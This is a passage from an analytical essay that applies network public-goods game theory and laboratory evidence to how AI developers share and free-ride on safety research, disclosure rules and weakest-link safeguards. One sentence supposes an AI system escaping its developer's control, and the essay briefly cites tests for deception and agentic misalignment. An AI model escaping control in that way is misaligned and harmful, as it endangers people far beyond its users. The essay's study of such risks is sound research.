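| Star | 0.5 | Hub 0, others 1 | 3 |

Two networks with the same number of links can have quite different outcomes. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players in which everyone has three links. In the first, the players form two groups of three, and each player is linked to everyone in the other group and nobody in its own. The lowest eigenvalue is −3. In the second, each group is a triangle of linked players, and each player has one link to the other group, which gives a lowest eigenvalue of −2. At δ = 0.4, equal effort by all six is stable in the second network but not in the first, where one group ends up doing all the work. When a player's effort slips in the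 second network, the other members of its triangle can see each other respond, so they share the adjustment. In the first, all three players in the opposite group respond in full because they aren't linked to one another.

They apply the same idea to company research. Eight firms are split evenly between two towns, and each is linked to two others in its own town. If four extra links connect the towns, giving every firm one partner in the other town, research becomes concentrated at a lower δ than if some of the extra links stay local. For AI, this suggests looking at whether the developers a laboratory follows also follow one another. They often will, since anyone can read published work, and this favours spreading the work across developers.

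The results above assume identical developers. Suppose instead that one of the four has lower costs, and that all four can use one another's findings. At δ = 0.5, a developer with a 10 percent cost advantage does about 0.78 units of work, nearly half the total, while the others still do about 0.31 each. The others stop completely only if half of its effort is enough for them. It must therefore want to do at least two units, which requires a cost advantage of about 29 percent. At δ = 0.9, an advantage of just over 5 percent is enough to make the others stop.

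A slight advantage is therefore enough for the law of the few to hold only when findings transfer almost perfectly. Work such as public tests, which rivals can use nearly as they are, should be more concentrated than work on defences that each developer must fit to its own product. With partial spillovers, a dominant contributor can still emerge if the difference between developers is more than slight, and differences of 29 percent between companies are not unusual.

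### When safety work gets harder as it goes on

Work also spreads out when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, because a developer who can already use much of others' work still finds that its own first bit of effort costs little. Galeotti and Goyal give an example in which cost rises with the square of the sum of a player's effort and link costs, and players pass findings on. With four players in a star and a link cost of 0.1, the hub does 0.42 and each of the others does 0.32. With six players, the hub does 0.36 and each of the others does 0.26. Everyone works in both cases, and total effort rises from 1.38 to 1.66 as the group grows, whereas with linear costs it would stay the same.

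They conclude that even here the roles become sharply different in a large group, because each outer player's effort shrinks towards zero while the hub's doesn't. That is true per player, but it is misleading about who does the work, because the outer players together do almost all of it. In their example, the hub's effort falls towards 0.1 while total effort approaches 9.

Rising costs do not always spread the work, though. Cheng and colleagues describe four players in two pairs. Each player can do at most one unit of work, and can use the work of both members of the other pair but not that of its own partner. One pair can still do everything if the first bit of effort has a high enough cost. In the running example, a free-rider with two units available from the other pair gains about 0.71 per unit from doing a little work itself. If the cost per unit starts at 0.8 and rises to 1, the free-rider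 stays idle and the working pair continues at full effort.

The spreading effect therefore depends both on large contributions being expensive and on small ones being cheap. Writing up a failure it has already found costs a developer very little, so rising costs should spread the work of incident reporting across many developers more readily than the work of research that needs a specialist team.

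### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested these predictions by paying people to play the games. In *Network structure and strategic investments*, Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2012) used the Bramoullé and Kranton model on fixed networks of four people. According to *Networks in the laboratory*, a survey of such experiments by Choi, Gallo and Kariv (2015), the study covered all six connected networks of that size. Groups very rarely reached an equilibrium, though they did so more often than if they had chosen at random. They coordinated within part of a network six or seven times as often as they reached an equilibrium across the whole network.

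In networks that have a stable specialised equilibrium, groups that settled almost always settled on such an equilibrium. This is the best laboratory evidence for the stability argument, but only a small minority of groups settled at all. People with more links contributed less, as one would expect if they were relying on their neighbours. Groups played an equilibrium most often in the star and in the network where everyone is linked to everyone else, perhaps because these are the easiest to understand.

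Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks*, tested the law of the few itself. They put 152 participants in Utrecht, with an average age of 21, in groups of four that changed every round. Each person chose how much effort to make and whom to link to, and could revise both continuously while seeing everyone else's effort, links and earnings. Rounds lasted about two minutes, ending at a random moment after 105 seconds, and only the choices in place at the end counted for payment.

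A person whose own and neighbours' effort totalled *y* units received *y*(29 − *y*) points. They paid 5 points for each unit of their own effort and 10, 24 or 36 points for each link they formed. Someone alone would do 12 units and net 144 points. In the equilibrium with a single hub, the hub also does 12 units and nets 144 points, while everyone else nets 194 if links cost 10. Cheap links also allow equilibria with several hubs, but when links cost 36 points, every equilibrium has a single hub.

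| | Link cost 10 | Link cost 24 | Link cost 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean links per group | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean total effort (theory: 12) | 15.2 | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| Median effort available to a person (theory: 12) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean number of hubs per group | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Mean effort of a hub | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Mean effort of everyone else | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Median group earnings | 680 | 636 | 611 |

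Here a hub is someone all three others linked to. The participants clearly did free-ride. Without sharing, four people would have done 48 units between them, but they did fewer than 20. The median person still had access to exactly the 12 units that the theory predicts.

Participants did not leave the work to one person. Groups very rarely reached an exact equilibrium, and only about a quarter had a pattern of links that fits one. When links cost 10, hubs made up 17 percent of participants and did 27 percent of the work. When links cost 36, one person in each group should in theory do all the work, but hubs did only about 7 units each and the others did between 4 and 5.

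When links were cheaper, the work was more spread out. Hubs did less, people formed more links, and total effort was more than a fifth lower at the lowest link cost than at the highest. The typical person still had 12 units available, so groups saved effort without losing findings, and their earnings rose. But they still earned less than they would have in the worst equilibrium, because they paid for extra links and repeated work that others had already done.

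Goyal and colleagues also gave one person in each group a cost of 3 per unit instead of 5. The theory predicts that this person will always be the only hub. The odds of being a hub were more than five times as high for the low-cost person as for the others. But when links cost 10, only 42 of the 79 hubs were low-cost players, and groups had no fewer hubs than when everyone had the same cost. Choi and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the study, call this only weak support for the predicted single-hub star.

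The most surprising result is that hubs earned more than the other participants in the experiment. In theory the hub is exploited, because it pays for work that others can use for the price of a link. But when each link cost 10 points, people with at least two incoming links earned about 174 points on average, and the others earned about 159.

The proposed explanation resembles the slipping hub in the star. A hub that does a little less than 12 units is still worth a link, so the others keep the link and make up the shortfall themselves. The hub can then use everything they add. But if the hub cuts back too far, the others will drop it or do enough themselves to be worth linking to. For a single hub and a link cost of 10, Goyal and colleagues calculate that the hub could go down to 10 units while the others do 2 each, for a total of 16. With a higher link cost, the total would be 21.6. These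 calculations match the direction of the results, but the researchers devised the explanation after seeing the data.

If the same thing happens among AI developers, a leading contributor may be able to cut its safety effort and count on smaller developers to fill the gap, so it is not necessarily a victim of free-riding. The smaller developers would have to notice the cut, which is easy when a screen shows everyone's effort but much harder when they see only what a company decides to publish.

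Experiments with groups of four people are about the right size to represent an industry with a handful of leading developers, but they cannot test the claim that the share of people who contribute approaches zero as groups grow. Choi and colleagues mention one experiment by Suri and Watts on networks of 24 people, but consider its payoffs and design too different to interpret using this theory.

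Companies may also behave differently from students. In ordinary public goods experiments, people tend to give more than self-interest predicts, and more still when they expect others to give. A company with shareholders might not do this. There is some field evidence that firms free-ride. Hendricks and Porter, cited by Bramoullé and colleagues, found that oil and gas companies drill fewer exploratory wells when they can learn from one another's results.

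## Does letting more developers see the work raise or lower safety?

Companies that drill fewer exploratory wells may be neglecting exploration, or they may have stopped duplicating one another's work. The effect of adding a link to an observation network is similarly uncertain. Bramoullé and Kranton point out that a link gives people access to more of a public good but also weakens their reason to produce it. A network with some links missing can therefore serve its members better than a complete one.

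In any equilibrium of the basic model, every developer has access to at least the stand-alone effort *e*\*, so a new link can lower safety only by taking away findings that some developers had beyond *e*\*. The link can also change the total cost of the work and which developers pay it.

### Two hubs that start reading each other

Suppose two hubs each exchange findings with four followers of its own, who have no other links. With the benefits and costs of the running example, in one equilibrium each hub does a full unit of safety work. The hubs net 1 each and the eight followers net 2 each, so joint welfare is 18.

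Now the hubs start reading each other's work. If both kept doing a full unit, each would have two units available and would cut back, so this is no longer an equilibrium. In the best equilibrium that remains, one hub does a full unit and the other stops. Findings travel only one link, so the idle hub's four followers can't use the working hub's findings, and each must do a full unit. The idle hub can now use five units and nets 2√5, or about 4.47, instead of 1. Its followers lose 1 each, and joint welfare falls to about 17.5.

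*Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) gives a starker version with two hubs and five followers per hub. One piece of information is worth 1 to each player, and any more is worthless. If acquiring it lowers a player's payoff by *c*, linking the hubs cuts the total payoff from 12 − 2*c* to 12 − 6*c* at best, because six players have to acquire it instead of two.

The effect of the link depends on how many followers each hub has. With three followers per hub in the running example, the gain to the idle hub exactly cancels the loss to its followers. With fewer than three, the link helps. Two developers with no followers gain the most, since the link only saves them from doing the same work twice.

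Linking the hubs raises total safety effort from 2 units to 5. The developers lose because too many of them are working on safety, but the public has little reason to regret that. The table lists every equilibrium before and after the link, and its last column assumes that the public gains as much from the findings as the developers do.

| Who works | Total effort | Developers' joint welfare | Joint welfare with the public |
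|---|---|---|---|
| No link: both hubs | 2 | 18 | 38 |
| No link: one hub and the other's followers | 5 | 17 | 39 |
| No link: all eight followers | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| Hubs linked: one hub and the other's followers | 5 | 17.5 | 39.9 |
| Hubs linked: all eight followers | 8 | 16 | 40 |

If one hub was idle, the same link raises the developers' welfare from 17 to about 17.5, because the idle hub gains a unit it couldn't use before. If both hubs were idle, the link changes nothing. This last case may be the most relevant, because an equilibrium in which followers rely only on a working hub breaks down after a small deviation. The only stable equilibrium, with or without the link, has all eight followers working.

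In a specialised equilibrium, a new link forces someone to change their effort only if it connects two workers. A link between a worker and a free-rider gives the free-rider more to use and leaves everyone's effort unchanged. For instance, if one hub links to a follower of the other hub, that follower has two units to use instead of one, and joint welfare rises from 18 to about 18.8.

### A missing link that helps

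In one case from the four-developer example, a new link does lower safety, and the better arrangement is also stable. Suppose A, B, C and D can all use one another's findings, except that A and C can't see each other's. A and C each do a full unit of safety effort. B and D do nothing themselves and use both units. A and C net 1 each, B and D net about 2.83 each, and joint welfare is about 7.66.

If A and C gain access to each other's findings, all four developers can see one another's findings, and together they supply one unit. Joint welfare falls to 7, or from about 17.3 to 15 if the public gains as much as the developers. B and D have half as many findings to use as before, and nobody has more.

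A and C would still want the link. Together they net 2 without it and at least 3 with it, because they no longer both have to do a full unit. The loss falls on B and D, who have no say. So developers that choose their own links can form too many, even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone.

### Developers that read but do not publish

When a developer reads its rivals' papers but publishes nothing, information flows only one way, and how safety work is divided among the developers then depends on who can see whose findings.

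*Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* describes these patterns using kernels, an idea from graph theory. A group of developers is a kernel if no member can see another member's findings and every developer outside the group can see the findings of at least one member. The workers in a specialised equilibrium always form a kernel, and every kernel gives a specialised equilibrium, for the same reasons as with two-way links.

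The ring of three from the basic model, in which A sees B, B sees C and C sees A, has no kernel. One developer can't form a kernel because only one of the other two sees it, and no two developers can because one of them sees the other. That is why the ring's only equilibrium has each developer doing half of *e*\*.

The theory usually can't predict which developers will work in a two-way network, but it can in a one-way network without loops, which has exactly one specialised equilibrium. A developer that can see nobody has to work, and anyone who can see that developer free-rides. Applying the same two steps repeatedly to the remaining developers determines what each of them does. Suppose A can read only B, B only C, and C only D, perhaps because each learns from the company just ahead of it. D can see nobody, so it works and C free-rides. B can see only C, which is idle, so B has to work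 and A free-rides on B.

The December 2025 analysis proves that greater reciprocity, which means turning one-way links into two-way links, never destroys a specialised equilibrium and may create new ones. In the ring of three, if B can also see A, A alone forms a kernel. A does a full unit of effort and the others do none, so total effort falls from 1.5 to 1 and joint welfare rises from 4.5 to 5. The analysis concludes that fostering reciprocity is unambiguously good for welfare.

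That claim is too strong, because an equilibrium can remain an equilibrium but become unstable. Suppose three outer developers can see the findings of a hub developer that can't see theirs. The hub has to do a full unit of work whatever they do, so it recovers from any slip, and joint welfare is 7. If the hub can also see the outer developers' findings, a small slip by the hub starts the unravelling described earlier, which ends with the three outer developers working and joint welfare at about 6.46. As before, the ranking of the two arrangements reverses if we also count the public's benefit.

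### One network, several levels of welfare

On the same network, developers can end up better or worse off depending on which equilibrium they reach. In the line A–B–C–D with two-way links, every equilibrium takes two units of effort. But joint welfare is 6 if A and D do the work and about 6.83 if A and C do, because B can then use both units.

Pandit and Kulkarni show that the ranking of equilibria depends on what findings are worth to a developer that already has *e*\*. They work out two extremes, holding *b*(*e*\*) fixed. If further findings are worthless, the joint welfare of *n* developers is

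*n* × *b*(*e*\*) − *c* × (total effort)

so the best equilibrium is the cheapest one. If further findings remain worth almost what they cost, joint welfare approaches

*n* × (*b*(*e*\*) − *c* × *e*\*) + *c* × (the sum of each developer's effort times its number of neighbours)

and the best equilibrium puts the work where the most developers can see it.

In a two-way ring of four developers, the better way to divide the work depends on the value of extra findings. Each developer can do a third of a unit, or two on opposite sides of the ring can do a full unit each. Equal sharing gives every developer access to exactly one unit, so joint welfare is about 6.67 whatever further findings are worth. If two do all the work, the other two each have access to an extra unit. Joint welfare is then 6 if the extra unit is worthless, about 7.66 with the square-root benefit, and close to 8 if the extra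 unit is worth nearly as much as the effort of producing it.

For AI developers, it therefore matters how much a second finding of the same kind adds. A second test for deception may well catch failures that the first misses, which favours having two teams work on it, but a second copy of the same software tool adds very little.

Pandit and Kulkarni also find that when a developer's only neighbour has other links, splitting the work between the two always yields lower welfare than having the neighbour do all of it. In the line, suppose A and B do half a unit each and D does a full unit. Moving A's half to B takes no extra effort overall and gives C more to use, so joint welfare rises from about 6.45 to 6.83. But B is worse off and has no reason to volunteer. In the model, only chance moves the developers out of this seemingly fair split.

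### When developers don't know the network

All these equilibria assume that developers know what their neighbours do. A developer may know how many rivals it can learn from without knowing whom those rivals can learn from. Galeotti and colleagues study players who know only how many links they have and how links are distributed across the network. Each player either does the work or doesn't, and one neighbour's work is enough.

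If efforts are substitutes and neighbours' numbers of links are independent of one's own, there is a single symmetric equilibrium, in which players with few links work and players with many links don't. This is because each extra link is another chance that somebody else has done the work. The better-connected players still end up better off. In the star network, the only remaining prediction is that the hub does no work. The stability argument and the results for partial spillovers supported the same conclusion.

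Adding links has two opposing effects. In one example, the benefit is 1 and the cost is 25/64 (about 0.39). At first, a neighbour is equally likely to have one link or two. Players with one link work and those with two don't, so a neighbour works with probability 1/2. After everyone gains a link, players with two links work with probability 3/4 and those with three never work. Players with a given number of links now work at least as much as before, but the probability that a neighbour works falls to 3/8.

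Uncertainty also removes the guarantee that everyone has access to *e*\*. In the original network, a player with two links does nothing, and one time in four neither neighbour has done anything either. Two AI developers could likewise both neglect a danger if each assumed that the other had covered it. Leading developers are few and know one another, so they probably know the network better than they know one another's unpublished work, but either kind of ignorance leads them to rely on effort that may not exist.

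### Four forms of disclosure

The analysis below applies these network models to AI disclosure rules, which they were not derived for. It keeps the assumptions of the running example, including that the four developers are identical and lose nothing when a rival benefits.

| Form of disclosure | Who works | Total effort | Findings each can use | Developers' joint welfare | Joint welfare with the public |
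|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Any split of 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Club of three, outsider shut out | Club shares 1, outsider does 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Club of three that also reads the outsider | Outsider does 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Bilateral exchange, two separate pairs | Each pair shares 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Bilateral exchange in a ring (stable case) | Two opposite developers do 1 each | 2 | 1 or 2 | 7.66 | 17.3 |
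| Central body that passes nothing on | Each does 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Central body that passes everything on | Any split of 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 15 |

In most rows, each developer ends up with the same one unit of findings. The form of disclosure mainly determines who does the work and how much of it is duplicated.

Full publication avoids all duplication but leaves total safety effort at what one developer would do alone. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024) reach a similar result in *Experimentation in Networks*, which models research over time. Their players, such as farmers trying a new crop, see their neighbours' successes but not their efforts, and give up if they go long enough without seeing a success. When everyone can see everyone, the group experiments only as much as one person would alone, though it learns faster. When players form an endless line, they eventually learn the truth, but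 slowly. Welfare is highest in networks between these two extremes. They prove this for very large networks, so we can't use the result to work out how many links five AI companies should have.

Some field evidence supports the trade-off. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study by Fetter and colleagues of rules that made shale gas companies disclose the chemicals they used. Better disclosure helped companies learn from one another but reduced innovation. The study shows that companies can respond to compulsory openness by discovering less, though it doesn't show that publication would reduce AI safety research by a similar amount.

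The effect of sharing findings inside a club depends on whether its members can also use findings from outside. Suppose there is a club of three developers and one outsider. If the members can't use the outsider's findings, the club and the outsider each do a full unit of safety work, so the work is done twice. If the members can read what the outsider publishes but keep their own findings private, the outsider forms a kernel by itself. It can't see anyone else's findings, so it has to do a full unit, and all three members free-ride on it. If the outsider is a small company or a university group, the developers with the most resources could end up doing the least of the work that others can use.

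The effect of **bilateral exchange**, such as the 2025 arrangement in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, depends on how the pairs are connected. Two isolated pairs do no better than a club. In a ring, each developer exchanges findings with two others, so the two workers don't see each other's findings, but each free-rider sees both workers' findings. The ring is the only arrangement in the table that gives anyone more than one unit. It relies on confidentiality, because if partners pass findings on, it becomes full publication.

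In *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025) study contributors who each choose at most *k* others to share with. Suppose each of four developers can share with one other. If A shares with B and C shares with D, two developers have to work. If A, B and C all share with D, three have to work, and none gains by changing its choice alone. Deligkas and colleagues prove that the worst equilibrium can need up to *k* + 1 times as many contributors as necessary. When *k* is 1, the best equilibrium needs only the minimum, provided an equilibrium without randomising exists. They count extra contributors as waste because a second copy of the good is worthless in their model. With the square-root benefit, however, D gains from all three units it receives, and the developers get about 6.46 in total when three work, compared with 6 when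 two do.

**Reports to one central body** affect developers' safety effort only through what the body sends back. If the body keeps every finding to itself, each developer acts as if it were alone. For example, the body could know about four units of work while each developer benefits from only one. Such reporting might still be useful for other reasons, such as letting a government see how capable a model is. If the body circulates every finding, the result is the same as full publication, at least among the developers it serves.

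Circulating findings in a less useful form is a poor compromise. If each finding loses half its value when shared, total effort rises from 1 to 1.6, as it did with partial spillovers. But the extra effort only replaces the value the body removed, so each developer still has findings worth exactly one unit, and joint welfare falls from 7 to 6.4.

Delaying the release of findings preserves effort only if going without them in the meantime hurts a developer enough to make waiting unattractive. If each developer did a full unit, expecting nothing from the others, and the body then released all four units to everyone, each developer would net 3. But a developer that foresees the release can do nothing, wait for the others' three units and net about 3.46. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find the same incentive in their model, where people experiment less when they expect to learn from others later.

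## What if safety depends on the least careful developer, or on doing one's own research?

In every model so far, the efforts a developer can use add up, and a developer is safe if it has enough findings. But suppose one company publishes an excellent method for stopping models from helping to build weapons, and another company ignores it. Anyone who wants such help will go to the second company, so total effort is a poor measure of the remaining danger.

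In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three rules by which individual efforts can produce a common result. Under the sum rule, the result depends on the total effort. Under the best-shot rule, it depends only on the largest single effort, and under the weakest-link rule, only on the smallest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the rules to computer systems that many people maintain, and illustrated them with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on its builders' total work. If its height varies, the lowest point matters most, and if the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

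### Three developers under three rules

In Varian's model, people differ in how much they value a working system and in what a unit of effort costs them. The ratio of value to cost determines how much each would do alone. Take three developers, A, B and C, that value safety at 3, 2 and 1 and pay 1 for each unit of effort. Each one's payoff is

*v* × 2√*S* − *x*

where *v* is its value, *x* is its own effort and *S* is the level of safety that the rule produces for everyone. A developer on its own stops where *v*/√*x* = 1, which means that it does *v*² units. A would do 9, B would do 4, and C, which is the developer from the running example, would do 1.

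Under the sum rule, A does all 9 units. B and C do nothing, because this is already more safety than they would produce on their own. Varian shows that whenever the ratios differ, the developer with the highest ratio does all the work and the rest free-ride. The work can therefore fall to the developer that cares most about safety, even when another could do it at lower cost.

Under the weakest-link rule, no developer gains by doing more than the least active one, because the extra effort doesn't raise the level of safety. C won't do more than 1 unit, so A and B stop at 1 as well. Nobody free-rides, since a developer that cut its effort would lower the level of safety for itself too. The result is still bad for A, which would be willing to do 9 units if the others did the same.

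The best-shot rule has a second equilibrium besides the one Varian describes, in which he treats the rule as equivalent to the sum rule and A does the work. In the second, B does 4 units alone and A nets 12 by free-riding. To improve on B's effort, A would have to do all 9 units itself, which would net it only 9. Under the sum rule, A could add 5 units to B's 4 and net 13, so B would never be left doing the work. C can't be the only contributor under the best-shot rule, because its single unit is too little to keep A from stepping in. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove the general result that anyone whose preferred level is high enough to keep all the others from stepping in can end up doing the work alone. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, likewise find that the members of a group who value success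 most may free-ride on someone who values it less.

| Rule | Who works | Level of safety | A nets | B nets | C nets | Joint welfare | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A does 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 27 | 36 |
| Best shot | A does 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 27 | 36 |
| Best shot | B does 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| Weakest link | Each does 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

Under best shot, each of A and B would like the other to do the work. Cornes and Hartley show that a payment can settle which of them does it. In their example, two players have 8 units of income each, and the one that does the work spends 4. If that player instead gives 4 units to the other, the other becomes the only possible contributor and spends 6, and both are better off. Similarly, a developer that expects to be left with a piece of research might do better to pay someone else to do it.

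The weakest-link row has the lowest welfare, but free-riding is not the cause. Welfare falls short of the best joint outcome because the three developers differ. If they were identical, their best equilibrium would also be the best outcome they could reach together, however many there were. Joint welfare is highest when each does 4 units, which would raise A's payoff from 5 to 8 and B's from 3 to 4 but lower C's from 1 to 0. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his earlier article, Hirshleifer (1985) makes the same point about two people. The equilibrium is at the level the less willing person prefers, and the efficient level is higher.

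New entrants also have opposite effects under the two rules. Suppose a fourth developer joins with a value of 0.5, so it would do only 0.25 units alone. Under the sum rule nothing changes, because A still does 9. Under weakest link, safety falls from 1 to 0.25. If the fourth developer's value were 4 instead, safety would rise to 16 under the sum rule and stay at 1 under weakest link. Varian concludes that as the number of people grows, systems become more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under weakest link.

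The rules also call for different kinds of liability. With summed efforts, a court can make the developer with the lowest cost of effort pay for everyone's losses, and that developer will then put in the right amount of effort. The developers it compensates have no reason to take care, but the best outcome doesn't need their effort. Under weakest link, the best outcome needs effort from every developer, so Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a developer pays for the others' losses only if its effort fell below a set standard. In the example, the standard would be 4 units, and C would meet it to avoid paying for A's and B's losses as well as bearing its own.

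Voluntary payments are less reliable. In *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove that no system of taxes and rewards can always produce the best effort, cover its own costs and keep everyone willing to take part. A user that leaves still benefits from the security of those who stay. One of their two proofs uses a close approximation to weakest link. In that example, though, the problem arises only in large groups, and the closer the rule is to pure weakest link, the larger the group must be. A handful of AI developers might therefore avoid the problem.

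### Trust, and who goes first

In the earlier choice between one unit of effort and none, a developer that trusted the other to work did best to do nothing. Under weakest link, it does best to work too. If both work, each nets 1. A developer that works alone loses 1, and if neither works, both get nothing. A developer should therefore work only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will.

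If three other developers must all work, a developer has to be about 79 percent sure that each of them will, assuming their decisions are independent. This is much closer to what Askell and colleagues had in mind when they put trust first among the factors that favour cooperation. Bramoullé and Kranton describe a related pattern in which each player adopts a new technology once a large enough share of its neighbours has done so.

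This dependence on trust makes the weakest-link row of the table optimistic. Every common level between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, including the one in which all three do nothing because each expects the others to do nothing. Hirshleifer assumed that people would settle on the best of these. Cornes and Hartley report that experiments haven't supported this assumption, and they give a theoretical reason to doubt it. If the rule is nearly weakest link, an extra unit from one of four equal contributors raises the common level by only about a quarter of a unit, so each has much less reason to contribute. In one of their examples, a player acting alone would give half its income, but each of four players gives only a fifth.

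Letting people move in turn solves the problem under weakest link. If A visibly puts in one unit of effort first, the others know a matching unit won't be wasted. Varian shows that the best equilibrium is then the only one.

Under the sum rule, safety can fall if developers choose in turn instead of at the same time. Suppose A goes first and commits to doing no work. B then does 4 units, and A nets 12 instead of 9, but safety falls from 9 to 4. Varian advises letting the people with the lower ratios go first, because they can't shift the work onto someone who wants less safety than they do. But a developer hasn't really committed to doing no safety work if it can hire safety researchers next year.

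In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the three rules with people. The theory predicted the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. The results strongly confirmed this when participants moved in turn, but showed only partial progress toward it when they moved simultaneously. A developer deciding whether to adopt a costly safeguard is better placed if it can see who has already adopted it.

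### Which rule fits which kind of safety work

Blomquist and colleagues connect all three rules to AI safety. They suggest that formal verification, or mathematically proving that a system behaves as intended, could be a best shot. They compare basic safety capabilities and monitoring to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak in one can spread to the rest. Their third example is shared standards for assessing safety, which need contributions from many parties. These arguments rely on analogy, and asking what a second developer's effort adds is a better test.

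A second developer's work often adds little to the discovery of a method. Once one developer has a training method that makes deception rare, a rival's weaker method for the same purpose is of no use, and three half-finished methods don't make a finished one. Discovery is therefore a best-shot problem, meaning that the result depends on the most successful effort. The fit is imperfect because nobody knows beforehand which attempt will succeed. If each team has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a method, adding a second team raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 30 to 51 percent.

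When developers look for flaws, the benefit is closer to a sum of their efforts. Two teams that look for jailbreaks will usually each find some that the other missed, and every developer can learn from the combined list. They will also find some of the same ones, so the value of the list grows more slowly than the effort behind it, consistent with the square root in the running example.

Applying a safety method resembles a weakest-link problem when one careless developer is enough to cause harm that can reach everyone. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try one model after another, so the risk depends on the least guarded one. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would also endanger people who had never used it.

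Many other harms don't work this way. If a company's chatbot gives bad medical advice, most of the damage falls on that company's users, and better safeguards at other companies still protect theirs. Hirshleifer allows for cases between the weakest link and the sum of all efforts with a rule that weights efforts by rank, giving the smallest the most weight. Safeguards against misuse are probably closer to the weakest-link case, and safeguards for a product's own users closer to the sum.

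One piece of safety research can therefore fall under two rules, one for its discovery and another for its use. An observation network shows which developers can use a finding, but not which of them do. A published method doesn't protect anyone from a developer that doesn't use it, and even a developer that applies it may give up part of the added safety to go faster, as laboratories do in Gan's model of a race. Meta found a weakness in its model by running Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test, but to make the model safer, it had to change the model or the way people could use it.

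This distinction affects the reasons for publishing, because A gains nothing from C's use of its findings under the sum rule but gains a lot if application follows weakest link. Suppose A can build a tool that halves C's cost of applying a safeguard. C would then be willing to do 4 units instead of 1. B already is, so the common level could rise from 1 to 4. A's payoff would rise from 5 to 8, so A could spend up to 3 units on the tool, give it away, and want C to free-ride on it. This holds only if A loses nothing by lowering a rival's costs, and if C does little because of the cost rather than because it has no reason to care.

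### When using research takes research

C may also lack the expertise. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that companies do research partly so they can learn from their competitors and from universities and government laboratories. They called the ability to use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, explain that if a company can use its rivals' results only by doing research itself, those results give it a reason to do more research rather than less.

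The four-developer example shows the size of the effect. Benefits and costs are as before, but every unit of its own research now lets a developer use a further eighth of what the others have found. A developer that does *x* units while the others do *X* in total can use

*x* + (*x*/8) × *X* = *x* × (1 + *X*/8)

units. Its best response works out as 1 + *X*/8. More effort by the others now makes it do more, so efforts are complements.

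In equilibrium, each of the four developers does 1.6 units of research and can use a fifth of the others' findings. With a fixed spillover rate of 0.2, each can use the same fraction no matter how much research it does itself, and does only about 0.63 units. Total effort is 6.4 units when access depends on a developer's own research and 2.5 when the rate is fixed.

Productive rivals affect a developer's incentive to do research in two ways. The findings it already has from them make further research less valuable, but each unit of its own research also lets it use more of what they know. In the example, the second effect is larger because a developer that does no research can use none of its rivals' findings. If it could use half of those findings without any research, and a further eighth for each unit of its own, the first effect would be larger and each developer would do only about 0.53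 units. Whether safety efforts are substitutes or complements may therefore depend on how much of a published finding an inexperienced team can use.

Absorptive capacity doesn't remove the public-good problem. Aghion and Jaravel stress that there can be more research than there would be without spillovers, but still less than there should be. In the example, each developer nets 1.6. Each would net about 1.74 if all four did 2 units apiece, but none has a reason to go first.

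The effect may also fail for those furthest behind. Aghion and Jaravel note that a laggard with very little absorptive capacity may gain so little from new outside knowledge that it has no more reason than before to catch up. They discuss a similar problem in climate policy, where research on clean technology in rich countries could encourage poorer countries to invest in adopting it, but only if those countries first build their own technical abilities. Whether they would do so is an open empirical question.

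If safety research works like this, dividing the work between one expert developer and several free-riders is more dangerous than the basic model suggests. The division is efficient for discovering a method, because one good effort is enough. But the free-riders may be unable to apply what the expert publishes, and in the weakest-link case safety depends on them. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the expertise needed to apply safety knowledge is concentrated in particular institutions and regions, though they don't measure how much this slows the use of that knowledge.

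### What would show it

Evidence from other industries suggests that companies don't always do less research when competitors can learn from it. Cohen and Levinthal found that the ease of learning from others changes how strongly a company's ability to keep its results to itself affects its research spending. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they reported that spillovers were associated with more research in two groups of industries, though they didn't regard this as a direct test of their model. Ceccagnoli cites studies in which companies that did research were better at using outside knowledge. Chalioti's *Spillover feedback loops and strategic complements in R&D* (2019) shows in theory that companies may do more research even when their findings leak to competitors selling the same product, as long as spillovers make each company's research more productive.

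AI safety research might be different, because much of it reaches other developers as software. A company can download Petri and run it the same day. But xAI changed the grading of a public honesty test, and a team that had never thought about how models lie might not have seen the need to do that.

A proper test would follow individual findings after publication and record when each developer began to use them, how well they worked there, and how much related research that developer had already done. If absorptive capacity matters, developers with experience in interpretability, for example, should adopt a new interpretability method sooner and get more out of it than equally rich developers without that experience. The difference should be smaller for ready-made tests than for training methods. If it were small for both, free-riders would lose little by not doing their own research.

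That would show only that research helps developers use other people's findings. To show that efforts are complements, there would also have to be evidence that a developer did more of its own work on a subject because a rival had published more about it. Finding that both did more in the same year wouldn't be enough, since a newly discovered danger could have prompted both. A better comparison would use a change that affected only one developer's output, such as a company's lawyers allowing it to publish a backlog of finished safety research. Efforts would look like complements if the developers best able to use that research then hired more people in the same field, and like substitutes if they moved staff to other work.

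## What changes when developers that learn from one another also compete?

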